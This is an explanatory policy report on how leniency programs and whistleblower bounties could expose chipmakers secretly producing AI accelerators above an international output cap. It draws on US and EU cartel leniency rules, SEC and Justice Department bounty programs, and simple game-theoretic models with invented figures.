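# Leniency programs and whistleblower bounties for exposing covert chip production

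## What a limit on chip output is, and who would know it was broken

Leniency programs and whistleblower bounties help authorities learn about secret offences from people who took part in them or saw them happen. A leniency program reduces the penalty for a wrongdoer who confesses and cooperates. A bounty pays an individual whose information leads to a penalty. Competition authorities use leniency mainly against price-fixing, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays bounties for reports of securities violations. Some researchers now propose international agreements that would restrict the hardware behind artificial intelligence. These methods might expose a chipmaker that secretly made more chips than such an agreement allowed.

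An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built to train or run large AI models. *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), divides production into design, fabrication and packaging. Fabrication happens in a fab, a plant that makes chips on thin silicon discs called wafers, typically 300 millimetres across. Machines shine light through a photomask, a kind of stencil, to print a pattern on the wafer, then etch and coat it, repeating the process through hundreds of steps. Workers, usually at another site, cut the wafer into individual chips (dies), test them and package the good ones. The yield is the share of chips without defects.

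An output cap is an agreed limit on how many AI chips a firm or country may produce in a period. No such cap is in force. The closest is a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which would let a council led by the United States and China limit total annual production. The limit would leave room to replace aging chips and expand modestly, but stop any country from stockpiling enough to race ahead after quitting the treaty. The drafters concede that the political will for it does not exist. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight such proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* and found production caps in only two.

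A cap set below demand makes chips scarce, so buyers bid up the price. The cost of making one more chip hardly changes, because the fab, the machines and the photomasks are already there, so anyone who can sell outside the cap profits from the gap between price and cost. Chips are expensive even without a cap. Scher and colleagues put the 2025 price of sixteen H100s, a widely used Nvidia accelerator, at about $500,000, or some $31,000 each. US export controls have already created a shortage in China, and IAPS's *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act*, a brief on a bill in Congress, estimates that smugglers have probably brought in hundreds of thousands of advanced chips worth billions of dollars. A government might also want extra chips for military or strategic reasons, in which case the market price matters less.

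### Three forms of covert production

Covert production means making AI chips above the cap or at an undeclared site, and hiding it from the inspecting body, which is the international or foreign authority that checks compliance. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) distinguishes between fabs that declare their machines but under-report their output, fabs that hide extra machines at a declared site, and undeclared fabs.

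The simplest way to break the limit is to run undeclared wafers through a declared fab. AI chips and smartphone chips can be made with the same production processes, so a manager could record a batch of AI wafers as something else. Wafers can also leave a building half-finished. The research firm SemiAnalysis describes two fabs of the Chinese chipmaker SMIC that are connected by an automated overhead track. In practice they form one plant, but US export rules treat them as two. An inspector who counted only the wafers leaving one building by the front door would miss any that left on the track.

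A fab can hide chips without running extra wafers by reporting good ones as scrap. Some chips always fail, and outsiders have to rely on the fab's own count of how many. *COMA* (2019), a paper on locking chips against theft, warns of a version of this in which a foundry understates its yield during testing to obtain more chip identities than it should have. Suppose, using invented but plausible numbers, that a wafer holds 60 large AI chips and the true yield is 80 percent. A fab that runs 1,000 wafers gets 48,000 good chips. If it reports a yield of 70 percent, it declares 42,000 and keeps 6,000, worth nearly $190 million as finished accelerators at the 2025 price. The draft treaty counts defective chips as working ones until someone certifies their destruction, which would make such concealment harder if inspectors applied the rule inside the fab.

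An undeclared site is much harder to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that a covert fab could not make frontier AI chips today, because the plant would be too large and complex to build in secret, and they expect this to hold for some years. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, count fewer than 20 facilities that fabricate cutting-edge AI chips. But a plant's real owner can be hidden even when the building is in plain view. The trade paper DIGITIMES relays South Korean reports that Huawei controls 11 fabs through seven companies, behind various regional brand names. Under a cap, a plant like that could appear in satellite images and still be missing from its owner's declaration.

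### Following one undeclared batch

Chipmakers employ thousands of people, but most of them would not know about any cheating. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that fabricates almost all advanced AI chips, reported 90,557 employees in its *2025 Sustainability Report*. Its first fab in Phoenix, Arizona, had 3,000 workers in 2025 (Axios, *TSMC is booming in Phoenix — and it needs thousands of new workers*), and the company expects to have 6,000 there once three fabs are open.

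The same 6,000 chips could instead come from undeclared wafers. At 48 good chips per wafer, that would take 125 wafers, which fit into five standard carriers. TSMC shipped the equivalent of 15 million wafers in 2025.

The designer's engineers would probably see nothing. A new AI chip takes a year or more to design, but this batch repeats an existing product with photomasks that the fab already holds. Chip-security researchers call this overbuilding, and *A Survey on Split Manufacturing* (2020) lists it among the known hazards of sending a design to an outside foundry. The staff who store and clean the masks would handle them a little more often. If the designer is part of the scheme, its order managers and accountants would see purchases that appear in no declaration. A secret redesign, say to strip out a tracking feature, would require new masks and involve far more people.

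Inside the fab, machines do nearly all the carrying and processing. TSMC's annual report describes automated wafer transport between fab areas and software that schedules the work, and says only authorized staff can open any one customer's production data. A technician who clears a fault on an etching machine sees a carrier and a lot number. They may well know that the lot is an AI product, but nothing on the carrier shows whether it counts toward the cap. The planner who releases wafers into the line is better placed to know, and so is whoever compiles the figures for the inspecting body. To hide a breach, someone also has to make the production numbers agree with the reported ones, probably by altering the production software's records, and that person knows the cap is being broken.

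Tool servicing brings in outsiders. The most advanced lithography machines all come from one Dutch company, ASML, and field engineers from toolmakers like it can usually tell from a machine's logs how heavily it has been used. They would not notice 125 wafers, but they might notice a fab that ran a fifth above its declared level all year, and they would certainly notice a machine in a room that isn't on the plans. Suppliers of blank wafers and chemicals would also miss a small batch, because their orders ordinarily vary by that much, but sustained extra production would stand out.

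High-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside the processor, is a tighter check. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it, and an H100 package contains six stacks, so the batch needs 36,000 stacks. A fab acting without its customer's knowledge would have to explain why it was buying memory for another company's product. An account manager at the memory firm would see the order and could guess its purpose, but would also need to know the buyer's quota to recognize a breach.

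Packaging workers join the processor to its memory, so they can hardly mistake an AI chip for a phone chip. On the scrap route, they may receive dies that the fab's books list as rejects, and whoever moved those dies from one pile to the other knows it. Test engineers may have the best evidence, because every chip goes through electrical tests before packaging and more afterwards at extreme temperatures and voltages. A log of 6,000 passes for chips that officially failed is close to proof. But packaging and testing often happen at a contractor's plant, where staff see a customer's orders but don't know what that customer told an inspector. The designer's logistics staff could also notice the batch, since TSMC lets customers track fabrication, packaging, testing and transport online. Anyone hiding the batch would have to keep it out of that system or label it falsely.

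Buyers could also notice a breach. Under a registry like the one *ICtoken* (2024) proposes, overbuilt chips would be missing from the designer's account and nobody could sell them under the original brand. Purchasing staff would see odd paperwork, a missing warranty or an unfamiliar broker. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates chip smuggling, points out that every smuggled chip must be both diverted and resold, which leaves evidence at both steps. The same applies to chips made above a cap, unless the maker or its government keeps them.

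So many people would handle the batch, but far fewer, perhaps a few dozen, could tell that it was illegal. Nobody has counted them, and the number would depend on how the scheme was run. This smaller group is made up of insiders in the strict sense, meaning employees, contractors or suppliers' staff with direct knowledge of a violation. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, add local residents as possible sources, and they expect violators to respond by operating secretly and in smaller organizations. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, call the effectiveness of whistleblower programs unclear because it depends on the number and loyalty of accomplices.

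The number of people who could recognize a breach depends a good deal on whether the inspecting body publishes each fab's quota and declared output. If it does, a test engineer or a memory salesman could compare those figures with what they see at work. If the figures stay confidential, as chipmakers would surely prefer, most witnesses could not tell a breach from a legitimately busy month. Everyone who works at an undeclared fab knows that it exists, but they may sincerely believe that their government has declared it or obtained an exemption.

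### Amnesty, bounties and the difference from a cartel

Amnesty is full leniency, and authorities normally give it only to the first firm to confess. This restriction is meant to start a race, because each participant in a secret scheme knows that a partner could go to the authorities at any time and that whoever confesses second will be penalized. In chip production, the candidates for amnesty would be the fab's owner, the designer, the memory maker, the packaging contractor and the buyer. A firm can hand over contracts, production logs and test data in bulk, which no single employee could do safely.

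A bounty rewards individuals who report a violation, usually with a share of the penalty. The SEC's program pays between 10 and 30 percent. The money has to make up for a lost career and perhaps for worse. IAPS concedes in its brief on the American bill that potential whistleblowers have little reason to report a violator the authorities cannot effectively penalize, since they are unlikely to be paid. A state-owned fab that ignores foreign fines would be one such violator.

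Most of what economists and officials know about amnesty comes from cartels. A cartel is a secret agreement among competing firms to fix prices, rig bids or share markets, and its members hold output down together. Covert chip production instead pushes output above a limit that governments have set openly, and it may involve a single firm, a chain of suppliers and customers, or a state. A covert producer is most like a cartel member who cheats by quietly selling more than it promised the others.

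The difference affects who has a reason to report a violation. Cartel members compete with one another, so a confession that ruins the others can leave the confessor better off. A fab and its memory supplier don't compete, and a supplier that confesses loses a customer and may make its other customers wary. When one firm acts alone, it has no partner that might confess first, so amnesty can work only if the firm fears that an employee will report it. A cartel's customers overpay and want the scheme exposed, whereas buyers of covert chips get something they could not lawfully have had. The natural complainants are the chipmakers that respect the cap, because secret supply reduces their sales, but they see the cheating only from outside.

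The biggest difference between covert chip production and a cartel is that the state may be involved. A cartel normally hides from the government of the country where it operates, and that government can grant the amnesty, pay the bounty and protect the witness. With covert chip production, the host state, meaning the country where the fab is located, may have ordered the extra chips or may simply welcome them. Its prosecutors could then treat a report to the inspecting body as a leak of trade secrets or as espionage. A foreign authority can waive its own fines, but it cannot stop the host state from arresting an engineer who lives there.

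## The rules of existing programs: amnesty for firms and bounties for employees

Governments wrote their leniency and bounty rules to catch price-fixers and securities fraudsters. Anyone designing a program for chips would probably start from these rules, but some of their conditions would cause problems at a chip fab.

### American leniency for cartels

Price-fixing is a crime in the United States. The Sherman Act, the main federal law against cartels, allows fines of up to $100 million for a company and up to ten years in prison for a manager. The Justice Department's Antitrust Division, which prosecutes these cases, first offered leniency in 1978, overhauled the policy for companies in 1993 and added one for individuals in 1994.

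Under the 1978 program, prosecutors kept full discretion, so a firm could confess and still face charges, and firms rarely took the risk. The 1993 reform made leniency automatic for a firm that reported before any investigation and met six conditions. It also protected employees who cooperated and added a separate route to leniency for firms that came forward after an investigation had begun. The Justice Department's 1993 *Corporate Leniency Policy* defines leniency as not charging the firm criminally. The department has since rescinded that text but kept its structure.

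The current rules are in chapter *7-3.000* of the Justice Department's manual for federal prosecutors, where the two routes are called Type A and Type B.

| | Type A | Type B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Timing | Before the Division opens an investigation | Before or after, for firms that miss a Type A condition |
| What the Division may already have | No information about the offence from any other source | Information, but not yet evidence likely to convict this firm |
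| Room for discretion | None, once the firm meets the conditions | The Division must decide that leniency would not be unfair to others |
| Current directors, officers and employees | No charges if they cooperate | Protection is possible but not guaranteed |

The remaining conditions are nearly the same on both routes. The firm must confess as a company, because isolated confessions by executives don't count. It must cooperate until the case is over, do its best to repay the victims and improve its compliance program. It must not have coerced anyone into the cartel or clearly been its leader or originator.

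The condition that an applicant not be the scheme's leader or originator would matter a great deal for chips. A cartel of equals often has no single leader, so most members can apply. In a covert production scheme, the originator will usually be the fab's owner or the chip's designer, the two firms with the best evidence. If the rule were copied unchanged, it would leave amnesty to the memory supplier, the packaging contractor and the buyer.

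In 2022, the Justice Department's *Antitrust Division Updates Its Leniency Policy* announced that a company seeking leniency must report an offence promptly after discovering it. Under the Division's guidance, discovery occurs when the board or a company lawyer first hears of the conduct. The company may first conduct a short internal inquiry, but it loses its claim to leniency if it waits to see whether anyone will notice, and it has to prove that it reported promptly. Before 2022, a firm could find evidence of a cartel in its own files, quietly stop taking part, and hold off on confessing unless it needed leniency.

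Type A leniency covers people who work for the firm when it confesses. It does not automatically protect former employees or the staff of contractors and suppliers, and in a fab those staff include many of the people likely to notice a breach. An individual who took part can apply separately, under conditions similar to those of Type A. The Division must not have heard about the violation from anyone else, and the applicant must be candid, cooperate fully and not have led or coerced others. Someone who applies too late may still get immunity or a non-prosecution agreement, case by case.

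To apply, a firm asks for a marker, which holds its place in the queue while it gathers evidence. The firm has to say it has found signs of a criminal antitrust violation, give its name, and describe the industry or product precisely enough for the Division to check whether anyone is ahead. While one firm holds a marker, no other can get one for the same conspiracy. Once the firm has supplied enough information, the Division issues a conditional leniency letter. It normally issues the final letter after all the prosecutions are over.

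Amnesty ends only the criminal case. Customers can still sue, and American antitrust law normally lets them recover three times their loss from any member of the cartel, including losses on the other members' sales. Congress reduced this risk in 2004 with the Antitrust Criminal Penalty Enhancement and Reform Act (ACPERA), which it made permanent in 2020. Under the act, a leniency recipient that gives the plaintiffs satisfactory help owes only the actual damage from its own sales. If four firms each overcharged their customers by $25 million, a firm that confessed could in principle face a judgment of $300 million without the act, but would owe only $25 million under it. A judge decides whether the help was satisfactory, so the firm can't be certain of the lower figure when it applies for leniency.

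The arrangement applies only to criminal conspiracies under the Sherman Act. On March 10, 2026, the Justice Department adopted a single self-disclosure policy for corporate crime. According to Jones Day's *DOJ Announces New Corporate Enforcement Policy With Broader Reach* (2026), antitrust is the only exception. If Congress made it a crime to exceed a chip cap, the general policy would apply by default, so a first-to-confess rule for chips would need its own legal text.

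### European leniency

The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, can fine companies up to a tenth of their worldwide turnover but cannot imprison anyone. It has offered leniency since 1996 and, as of 2026, applies a notice from 2006, which its *Leniency* page summarizes. In a paper for the OECD, the Commission described the system as a race. The first firm to supply enough evidence for a targeted inspection, or enough to prove the cartel, pays no fine.

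Firms that come forward after the first can still have their fines reduced. This is the main difference from the American system, where they have to bargain with prosecutors over a plea. The first of these later firms to bring evidence of "significant added value" gets 30 to 50 percent off its fine, the next gets 20 to 30 percent, and any others get up to 20 percent. If four firms each faced a fine of €100 million and all cooperated, the first would pay nothing, the second €50 to €70 million, the third €70 to €80 million, and the fourth €80 to €100 million.

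Chambers' *Cartels 2025* (2025), a legal guide, describes further European Commission rules. A firm cannot have immunity if it concealed, falsified or destroyed relevant evidence, or if it coerced others into joining or staying in the cartel, though a firm that coerced others can still earn a reduced fine. Leaders and originators are not otherwise barred, so a European-style rule would let the organizer of a covert chip scheme apply as long as it hadn't forced its suppliers to take part. The Commission grants markers at its discretion and only to firms seeking full immunity. Documents written at the time of the cartel count for more than later, indirect evidence. Applicants must leave the cartel immediately, unless the Commission wants them to carry on so that a planned inspection stays secret. An authority that hoped to catch an undeclared batch of chips during production would also need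 the option of having an applicant carry on.

Firms can consult the Commission on a no-names basis, without revealing even their sector. That would be of limited use to chipmakers, because so few companies make advanced memory or fabricate leading AI chips that a vague description might identify the firm.

A bigger obstacle is that the notice covers secret dealings between competitors but excludes vertical restraints, which are agreements between a supplier and its customer. The European Commission reads "cartel" fairly broadly and has granted leniency in less traditional cases. Its FAQ cites one in which banana importers discussed the factors behind their weekly reference prices, but those companies were still rivals. A fab, its memory supplier and its packaging contractor are not rivals, so the present notice would exclude most of the firms that could confess to covert production.

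Immunity from fines also doesn't protect a firm from private lawsuits. *The Decline and Fall of the Leniency Programme in Europe* (2018) lists these lawsuits among the uncertainties that deter firms from applying, along with how long the investigations will last and whether the firm will actually receive immunity. The firm often doesn't yet know how far its own cartel reached. Europe's Damages Directive of 2014 gives it some protection. An immune firm normally has to compensate only its own direct and indirect customers or suppliers, and plaintiffs cannot obtain the confession itself. This relief is worth less than ACPERA's because European law has no treble damages to spare the firm.

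The Commission accepts anonymous tips from individuals but does not pay for them.

### The SEC's bounty

The SEC runs the best-known bounty program, which Congress created in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The law requires the SEC to pay people who voluntarily provide original information that leads to a successful case, according to *Whistleblower Program Rules*, the SEC's 2020 amendments. The money comes from a fund replenished by penalties, so payment doesn't depend on an annual vote in Congress. A case qualifies if the penalties exceed $1 million, and the whistleblower receives 10 to 30 percent of what the government actually collects. The SEC picks the percentage, and since 2020 it has presumed that the whistleblower should get the full 30 percent when that comes to $5 million or less.

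Information is original if it comes from the whistleblower's own knowledge or analysis and the SEC doesn't already have it from someone else. Analysis of public material can qualify if it reveals something that isn't apparent from the material. Under a chip program with the same rule, an outsider could earn a bounty by comparing customs records with a fab's declared output.

A tip counts as voluntary only if the person comes forward before the SEC or certain other bodies make a request or inquiry on the same subject. This definition was still in force in June 2026, according to the eCFR's *§ 240.21F-4 Other definitions* (the government's online rulebook). It makes sense for an agency that rarely visits the companies it polices. But inspectors at a declared fab would question staff all the time, and under the same rule a production planner who truthfully answered a direct question would get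 no bounty.

Company lawyers, internal auditors, compliance staff and senior officers who learned of the problem through internal reports also generally cannot collect a bounty, because companies rely on them to fix violations. Auditors, compliance staff and officers can usually claim one 120 days after telling the company's leadership about the problem or learning that it already knew. In a fab, the employee who compiles figures for the inspecting body, and who would have better evidence than most, might well count as compliance staff.

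Ordinary employees may report to the SEC directly or complain inside the company first. The Code of Federal Regulations (2021) credits employees for an internal complaint if the company passes the information on to the SEC. An employee who follows up with the SEC within 120 days is treated as having reported on the date of the internal complaint, so someone who reported in between does not take priority.

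Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 240.21F–9 Procedures for submitting original information* (2024), whistleblowers submit tips through an online portal or on a paper form called Form TCR. Anyone who wants to stay anonymous must have a lawyer, who checks the person's identity, keeps the signed form and deals with the SEC. Whistleblowers must identify themselves to the SEC before it pays them, but not to the public or their employer. A foreign engineer who wanted to stay anonymous would therefore need to find and trust an American lawyer, probably while living in a country that monitors its chip workers' communications.

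People who took part in the wrongdoing can collect awards, but they get no amnesty. The SEC may sue them, and a criminal conviction connected to the case rules out an award. When the SEC calculates an award, it excludes any penalty that the claimant must pay personally, and any penalty on a company that is based largely on conduct the claimant directed, planned or initiated. A manager who ran a fraud therefore can't profit from exposing it, but a clerk who followed orders can still receive an award, perhaps at a lower percentage.

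Whistleblowers of any nationality can qualify for SEC awards, and the agency has paid large ones to people living abroad. But its rules exclude anyone who was working for a foreign government, or for an "instrumentality" of one, when they learned the information. American courts applying the law against foreign bribery have treated some state-owned companies as instrumentalities. If the SEC read its rule the same way, engineers at a state-owned fab would be ineligible, and they may be the people an inspecting body most needs to hear from.

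Legal protection against retaliation is also weaker abroad. A Taiwanese compliance officer who had worked for the German company Siemens in China sued under the Dodd-Frank Act, saying the firm had fired him for raising concerns about corrupt payments. In 2014 a federal appeals court in New York ruled that the act's protection did not apply, because nearly all the events in the case took place outside the United States. A foreign engineer could therefore be eligible for a bounty of millions of dollars but have no remedy in American courts for being fired.

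The SEC pays only for tips about violations of securities law, but its program might already reach some covert chip production. If a chipmaker whose shares trade in New York, as TSMC's do, told investors it was respecting a cap while exceeding it, it could be misleading them about a serious legal risk. This would not apply to a wholly state-owned producer, which would have no such investors.

### Bounties for reporting cartels

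For most of the history of leniency, an American employee who reported a cartel could hope for immunity at best. On July 8, 2025, the Justice Department launched a bounty program with the US Postal Service. The Antitrust Division has no award fund like the SEC's, so it relies on the Postal Service's existing power to pay for information about offences that affect the mail service, its revenue or its property. A cartel can meet this condition by sending invoices by post.

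The Justice Department's *Whistleblower Rewards Program* has terms similar to the SEC's, but the Division decides whether to pay at all. The program requires criminal fines or other recoveries of at least $1 million and sets a presumptive award of 15 to 30 percent. Each report must include contact details for the whistleblower or a lawyer. A separate 2020 law forbids employers to punish people who report antitrust crimes, unless those people planned or initiated the offence.

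The first payment came in January 2026, when the Justice Department's *Antitrust Division and U.S. Postal Service Make First-Ever Whistleblower Payment* announced $1 million for a person whose information led to EBLOCK, a company that runs online auctions of used cars. In November 2020, EBLOCK had bought a smaller auction platform whose staff were rigging bids with people at another company. They shared confidential bidding data and used software to place fake bids in the names of real dealers. According to Morrison Foerster's *Antitrust Division Awards First $1 Million Whistleblower Payout*, EBLOCK found out about the bid-rigging after the purchase but did not immediately end the scheme, which ran until February 2022. The company agreed to pay a $3.28 million fine under a deferred prosecution agreement, which suspends the charges while it meets certain terms. The award was 30.5 percent of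 the fine. That is slightly above the published ceiling, probably because officials rounded up.

South Korea and Britain also pay for cartel tips, under different formulas. South Korea's Fair Trade Commission has offered rewards since the early 2000s and bases the amount on the size of the penalty and the strength of the evidence. For years the maximum reward was 3 billion won, roughly $2 million. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority has offered up to £250,000 since 2023, at its discretion. A memory-chip engineer in Korea could therefore expect far more than one in Britain, though either reward might be less than what a senior engineer would lose by never working in the industry again.

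All of these programs pay late, often years after the tip. On October 20, 2026, the Justice Department (2026) announced a bounty for reports of fraud that pays $10,000 to $30,000 as soon as prosecutors bring charges and leaves the whistleblower eligible for a larger award later. It covers fraud in health care and in programs run by certain federal departments, but not cartels. The Justice Department's *Whistleblower Rewards Program* (2026) limits the bounty to people who did not actively participate in the fraud and does not require a large fine or forfeiture. Such an early payment could be useful for exposing covert chip production, where the fine may be uncollectable and a witness may have to leave the country quickly, but $30,000 would not support a family in exile for long.

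### One firm and one employee, from first contact to decision

Suppose an American chip-packaging company has been fixing prices with two rivals. An internal auditor finds messages between sales managers and tells the company's chief lawyer. The company has now discovered the offence, so its duty to report promptly begins.

Outside lawyers for a company seeking leniency copy its managers' phones and then call the Antitrust Division, perhaps the next day. They name their client, the product and the general nature of the conduct. An official confirms that nobody else has reported it and grants a marker, commonly for 30 days at first. The lawyers use that time to interview staff and describe what they find to prosecutors. The Division then issues a conditional leniency letter, and for the next two or three years the company hands over documents and sends its managers to testify against the rivals.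 Customers sue in the meantime, and the company cooperates with them to limit its own damages. The Division issues the final letter when the last prosecution is over.

The Division can withdraw a conditional letter if it decides that the firm broke the terms. It withdrew the shipping company Stolt-Nielsen's letter and then indicted the company, but in 2007 a federal judge threw out the indictment, finding that the firm had kept to the agreement. Firms in a country with independent courts can take some comfort from this. An international inspecting body would have to earn firms' trust in another way, perhaps by letting an outside tribunal rule on disputed amnesties.

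A pricing analyst at the same company prepared the spreadsheets that the cartel used. The analyst hires a lawyer, who will take a share of any award. The lawyer's first concern is the analyst's own guilt, since the analyst knowingly helped, so the lawyer requests individual leniency as well as submitting a whistleblower report. An investigator calls back with questions, and then perhaps nothing happens for a year. Eventually the two rivals plead guilty and pay $40 million between them. At the usual percentages the award would be between $6 million and $12 million, but the Division could still decline to pay.

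The last stage would be more formal for a securities fraud. The SEC publishes a notice for every case with penalties above $1 million, and whistleblowers have 90 days to file a claim. Staff issue a preliminary decision, which the claimant can contest before the SEC makes a final one. Claimants can appeal a denial to a federal court, but they can't appeal the percentage they were awarded if it falls within the legal range.

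### How a bounty shortens the firm's time to confess

Suppose the analyst's report reached the Division on Tuesday, the day before the company's lawyers called. The company would no longer qualify for Type A leniency, because the Division would already have information from another source, even though the lawyers had moved quickly and done nothing wrong. They might not learn why they were too late, because the Division keeps its informants' identities confidential.

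The company could still get Type B leniency in exchange for its evidence if the analyst had sent only a vague account of odd meetings, because that would leave the Division without a case. Spreadsheets and messages might be enough to convict, in which case neither type of leniency would be available. The company therefore has most to fear from employees with documents, and it can't know which of them have already copied some.

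Even if the company received Type B leniency, its managers would be worse off than under Type A, because their protection would depend on the Division's discretion. Managers often decide whether the company confesses, and Type A's automatic protection gives them a personal reason to do so early. An employee's report can suddenly remove that protection.

Bounties mean that a firm in a three-member cartel, which used to worry mainly about its two rivals, now also has to worry about everyone at the three companies who knows. Suppose that 30 employees know and that each independently has a 1 percent chance of reporting in any given month. The chance that at least one reports is 26 percent in the first month and 84 percent within six months. These figures are invented, and real employees influence one another, but the example shows how quickly small individual risks add up. An official drew the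 same lesson for companies, that "the race is faster now", when the department announced the EBLOCK award.

The analyst also has reason to hurry. If the company gets its marker first and tells prosecutors everything, the analyst's information may no longer be new, and the bounty shrinks or disappears. Complaining internally is risky because it can prompt the company to confess. The SEC's 120-day rule protects people who complain internally first, but the Justice Department's page on the antitrust bounty mentions no such allowance. An adviser would probably tell the analyst to go straight to the government.

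Companies remain under pressure after an investigation opens. King & Spalding's *The Antitrust Division’s New Whistleblower Rewards Program* notes that the size of the award depends more on how useful the help is than on its timing, since prosecutors usually need several witnesses to explain and corroborate the evidence. More employees may therefore come forward while the company is still negotiating.

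Rushing to report can also hurt a firm. In late 2026, Law360's *Racing Against Whistleblowers Could Cost Companies* reported lawyers' warnings that rushed internal investigations and early reports in response to the new fraud bounty could backfire. For cartels, the marker solves part of this problem because a firm can claim its place in line with very little evidence, but it does not help a firm whose employee has already reported.

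Prosecutors have tried a more lenient rule for other corporate crimes. In 2024 the department's Criminal Division began a pilot program under which a company could still avoid charges after an employee had gone to the government, provided that the company reported the matter itself within 120 days of the employee's internal complaint and before prosecutors contacted it. The rule gives employees a reason to complain internally and companies a reason to listen. For covert chip production, 120 days would be too long, because a fab could finish an undeclared batch, ship the chips and rewrite its records in that time.

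Each authority runs its own queue for leniency. A marker from the US authorities does not hold a company's place with the European Commission, so a company in a worldwide cartel has to apply separately to each authority where it wants leniency. An employee's report to one authority does not automatically prevent the company from getting leniency from another, since authorities generally don't share such information without permission. A chip agreement whose members each ran their own program would have the same gaps, and a company that was not the first to report to the inspecting body might still obtain amnesty from its host state.

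## Theory: when amnesty makes partners in a secret scheme confess

A firm will apply for amnesty only if confessing leaves it better off than keeping quiet. Economists model this choice as a repeated game in which the same firms decide every year whether to stay loyal to a secret scheme or betray it. Courts will not enforce an illegal agreement, so the scheme lasts only as long as every member gains more by staying loyal.

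In *Leniency and Whistleblowers in Antitrust*, a survey of this research, Spagnolo points out that people who break the law together inevitably learn things that could convict their partners, while a lone offender can try to keep everyone else from knowing. Leniency is a way to obtain the evidence that partners hold against one another.

### The condition for keeping quiet

*Optimal Corporate Leniency Programs* (Harrington 2008) sets out a fuller version of the model below. Each firm earns a profit of π a year from the scheme. A firm that cheats on its partners earns G that year, but the partnership then ends and earns it nothing more. Each year, inspectors find the scheme with probability p, and every member then pays a fine of F. The discount factor δ is today's value of a dollar due in a year, so a steady income is worth one year's amount divided by 1 − δ. The firms resume the scheme after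 paying a fine, and one confession is enough to convict them all.

A loyal firm expects π − pF each year. A cheat collects G, but inspectors may still catch it for that year's conduct. Without amnesty, the scheme holds if loyalty is worth at least as much as cheating:

(π − pF) / (1 − δ) ≥ G − pF

Under an amnesty rule, a firm can cheat and confess at the same time, which removes the fine from the right-hand side:

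(π − pF) / (1 − δ) ≥ G

If the authority also pays the confessor a reward of R, the scheme holds only if:

(π − pF) / (1 − δ) ≥ G + R

Amnesty therefore adds pF, the expected fine, to the value of betrayal. If inspectors have no chance of finding the scheme on their own, pF is zero and amnesty alone adds no incentive to confess.

Solving for p shows that the scheme breaks when the chance of detection exceeds (π − (1 − δ)G) / (δF) without amnesty, or (π − (1 − δ)G) / F with it. Amnesty therefore multiplies this threshold by δ, a one-tenth reduction for firms that value next year's dollar at 90 cents.

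### An invented example

Suppose a fab, a packaging contractor and a memory supplier secretly make AI chips above an output cap. All figures are invented. Each firm earns $500 million a year from the scheme, faces a fine of $2 billion and has a discount factor of 0.9. The three don't compete, so none can steal the others' customers. The most a firm can earn in its final year in the scheme is therefore its usual $500 million, which it keeps if it confesses, so G is $500 million.

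Without amnesty, the scheme stops being profitable when inspectors have a 25 percent chance of finding it each year, because the expected fine then equals the profit. With amnesty, it collapses at 22.5 percent. The expected fine is then $450 million a year, which leaves $50 million in annual income. That income is worth $500 million in total, the same amount a partner would keep by confessing.

If the detection chance is only 10 percent, each firm expects to net $300 million a year, and the scheme is worth $3 billion to it. A firm that confesses gives up that $3 billion and gets $500 million, so it would need a reward of more than $2.5 billion to confess. The authority could fund this from the two partners' fines, which total $4 billion.

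Suppose instead that the three firms are rivals who fix prices, and that any of them could earn $1.4 billion in one year by secretly undercutting the others. Their scheme would break if the yearly chance of detection were above 20 percent without amnesty, or above 18 percent with it. The table gives these thresholds for each scheme.

| | Suppliers who don't compete | Rivals who can undercut |
| --- | --- | --- |
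| No amnesty | 25% | 20% |
| Amnesty | 22.5% | 18% |
| Amnesty and a $1 billion reward | 17.5% | 13% |
| Amnesty and a $2.5 billion reward | 10% | 5.5% |
| Amnesty and a $4 billion reward | 2.5% | Breaks even with no inspections |

Spagnolo argues that penalties can stop a cartel even when they are much too small to make it unprofitable, because its members are also tempted to cheat one another. In the example, price-fixing would remain profitable up to a detection chance of 25 percent, but the rivals stop trusting one another at 20 percent. The chip suppliers have no such gap, because a packaging contractor might withhold a last payment or keep a batch of finished chips, but it can't take over the fab's business. A covert supply chain should therefore be harder to break up than a cartel with the same profits and fines.

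The results also depend heavily on whether the scheme continues after inspectors find it. If discovery ended it permanently, amnesty would break the scheme at a detection chance of about 18 percent instead of 22.5 percent, and the reward needed at a 10 percent detection chance would fall from $2.5 billion to about $1.1 billion. Giving inspectors the power to close a fab or station people inside it would therefore make the necessary reward much smaller. The higher figures apply if the host state keeps the plant running.

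### Fear of the other partners

Harrington noticed that firms never confess in models where the chance of detection stays constant. They form a scheme only if confessing wouldn't benefit them, and nothing later changes that. Real cartels do confess, so Harrington let the chance of conviction vary from year to year. Firms collude while it is low. When it rises far enough, they stop, and may then rush to confess to the authority. In the example, the three chip firms might start the scheme when the yearly chance of conviction is 10 percent and confess when a new inspection agreement raises it to 23 percent.

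A firm may also confess because it expects a partner to do so. *Corporate Leniency Programs When Firms Have Private Information* separates this motive from the fear of conviction, using a model in which each firm has its own view of how strong the authority's case is. A memory supplier that has heard nothing from inspectors may still confess if it suspects that the fab has heard from them and will confess.

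Even a modest suspicion that a partner will confess can be enough to make a firm confess. In the example of the three chip firms with a detection chance of 10 percent, suppose the memory supplier also thinks there is a 5 percent chance each year that a partner will confess. Silence is still worth about $1.4 billion to it, against $450 million for confessing. If it puts the chance at 13 percent, silence is worth about $300 million and confessing about $370 million, so it confesses without any reward. Without the suspicion, it would need a reward of $2.5 billion to confess. These figures assume that a partner's confession ends the scheme and that two firms confessing in the same year are equally likely to be first.

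Spagnolo's *Divide et Impera* lists this added risk among the ways ordinary leniency can break up a cartel, along with protecting a defector from fines and from the other members' retaliation. The size of this risk among chip firms is hard to guess, since firms that have supplied one another for decades may trust each other more than rivals do.

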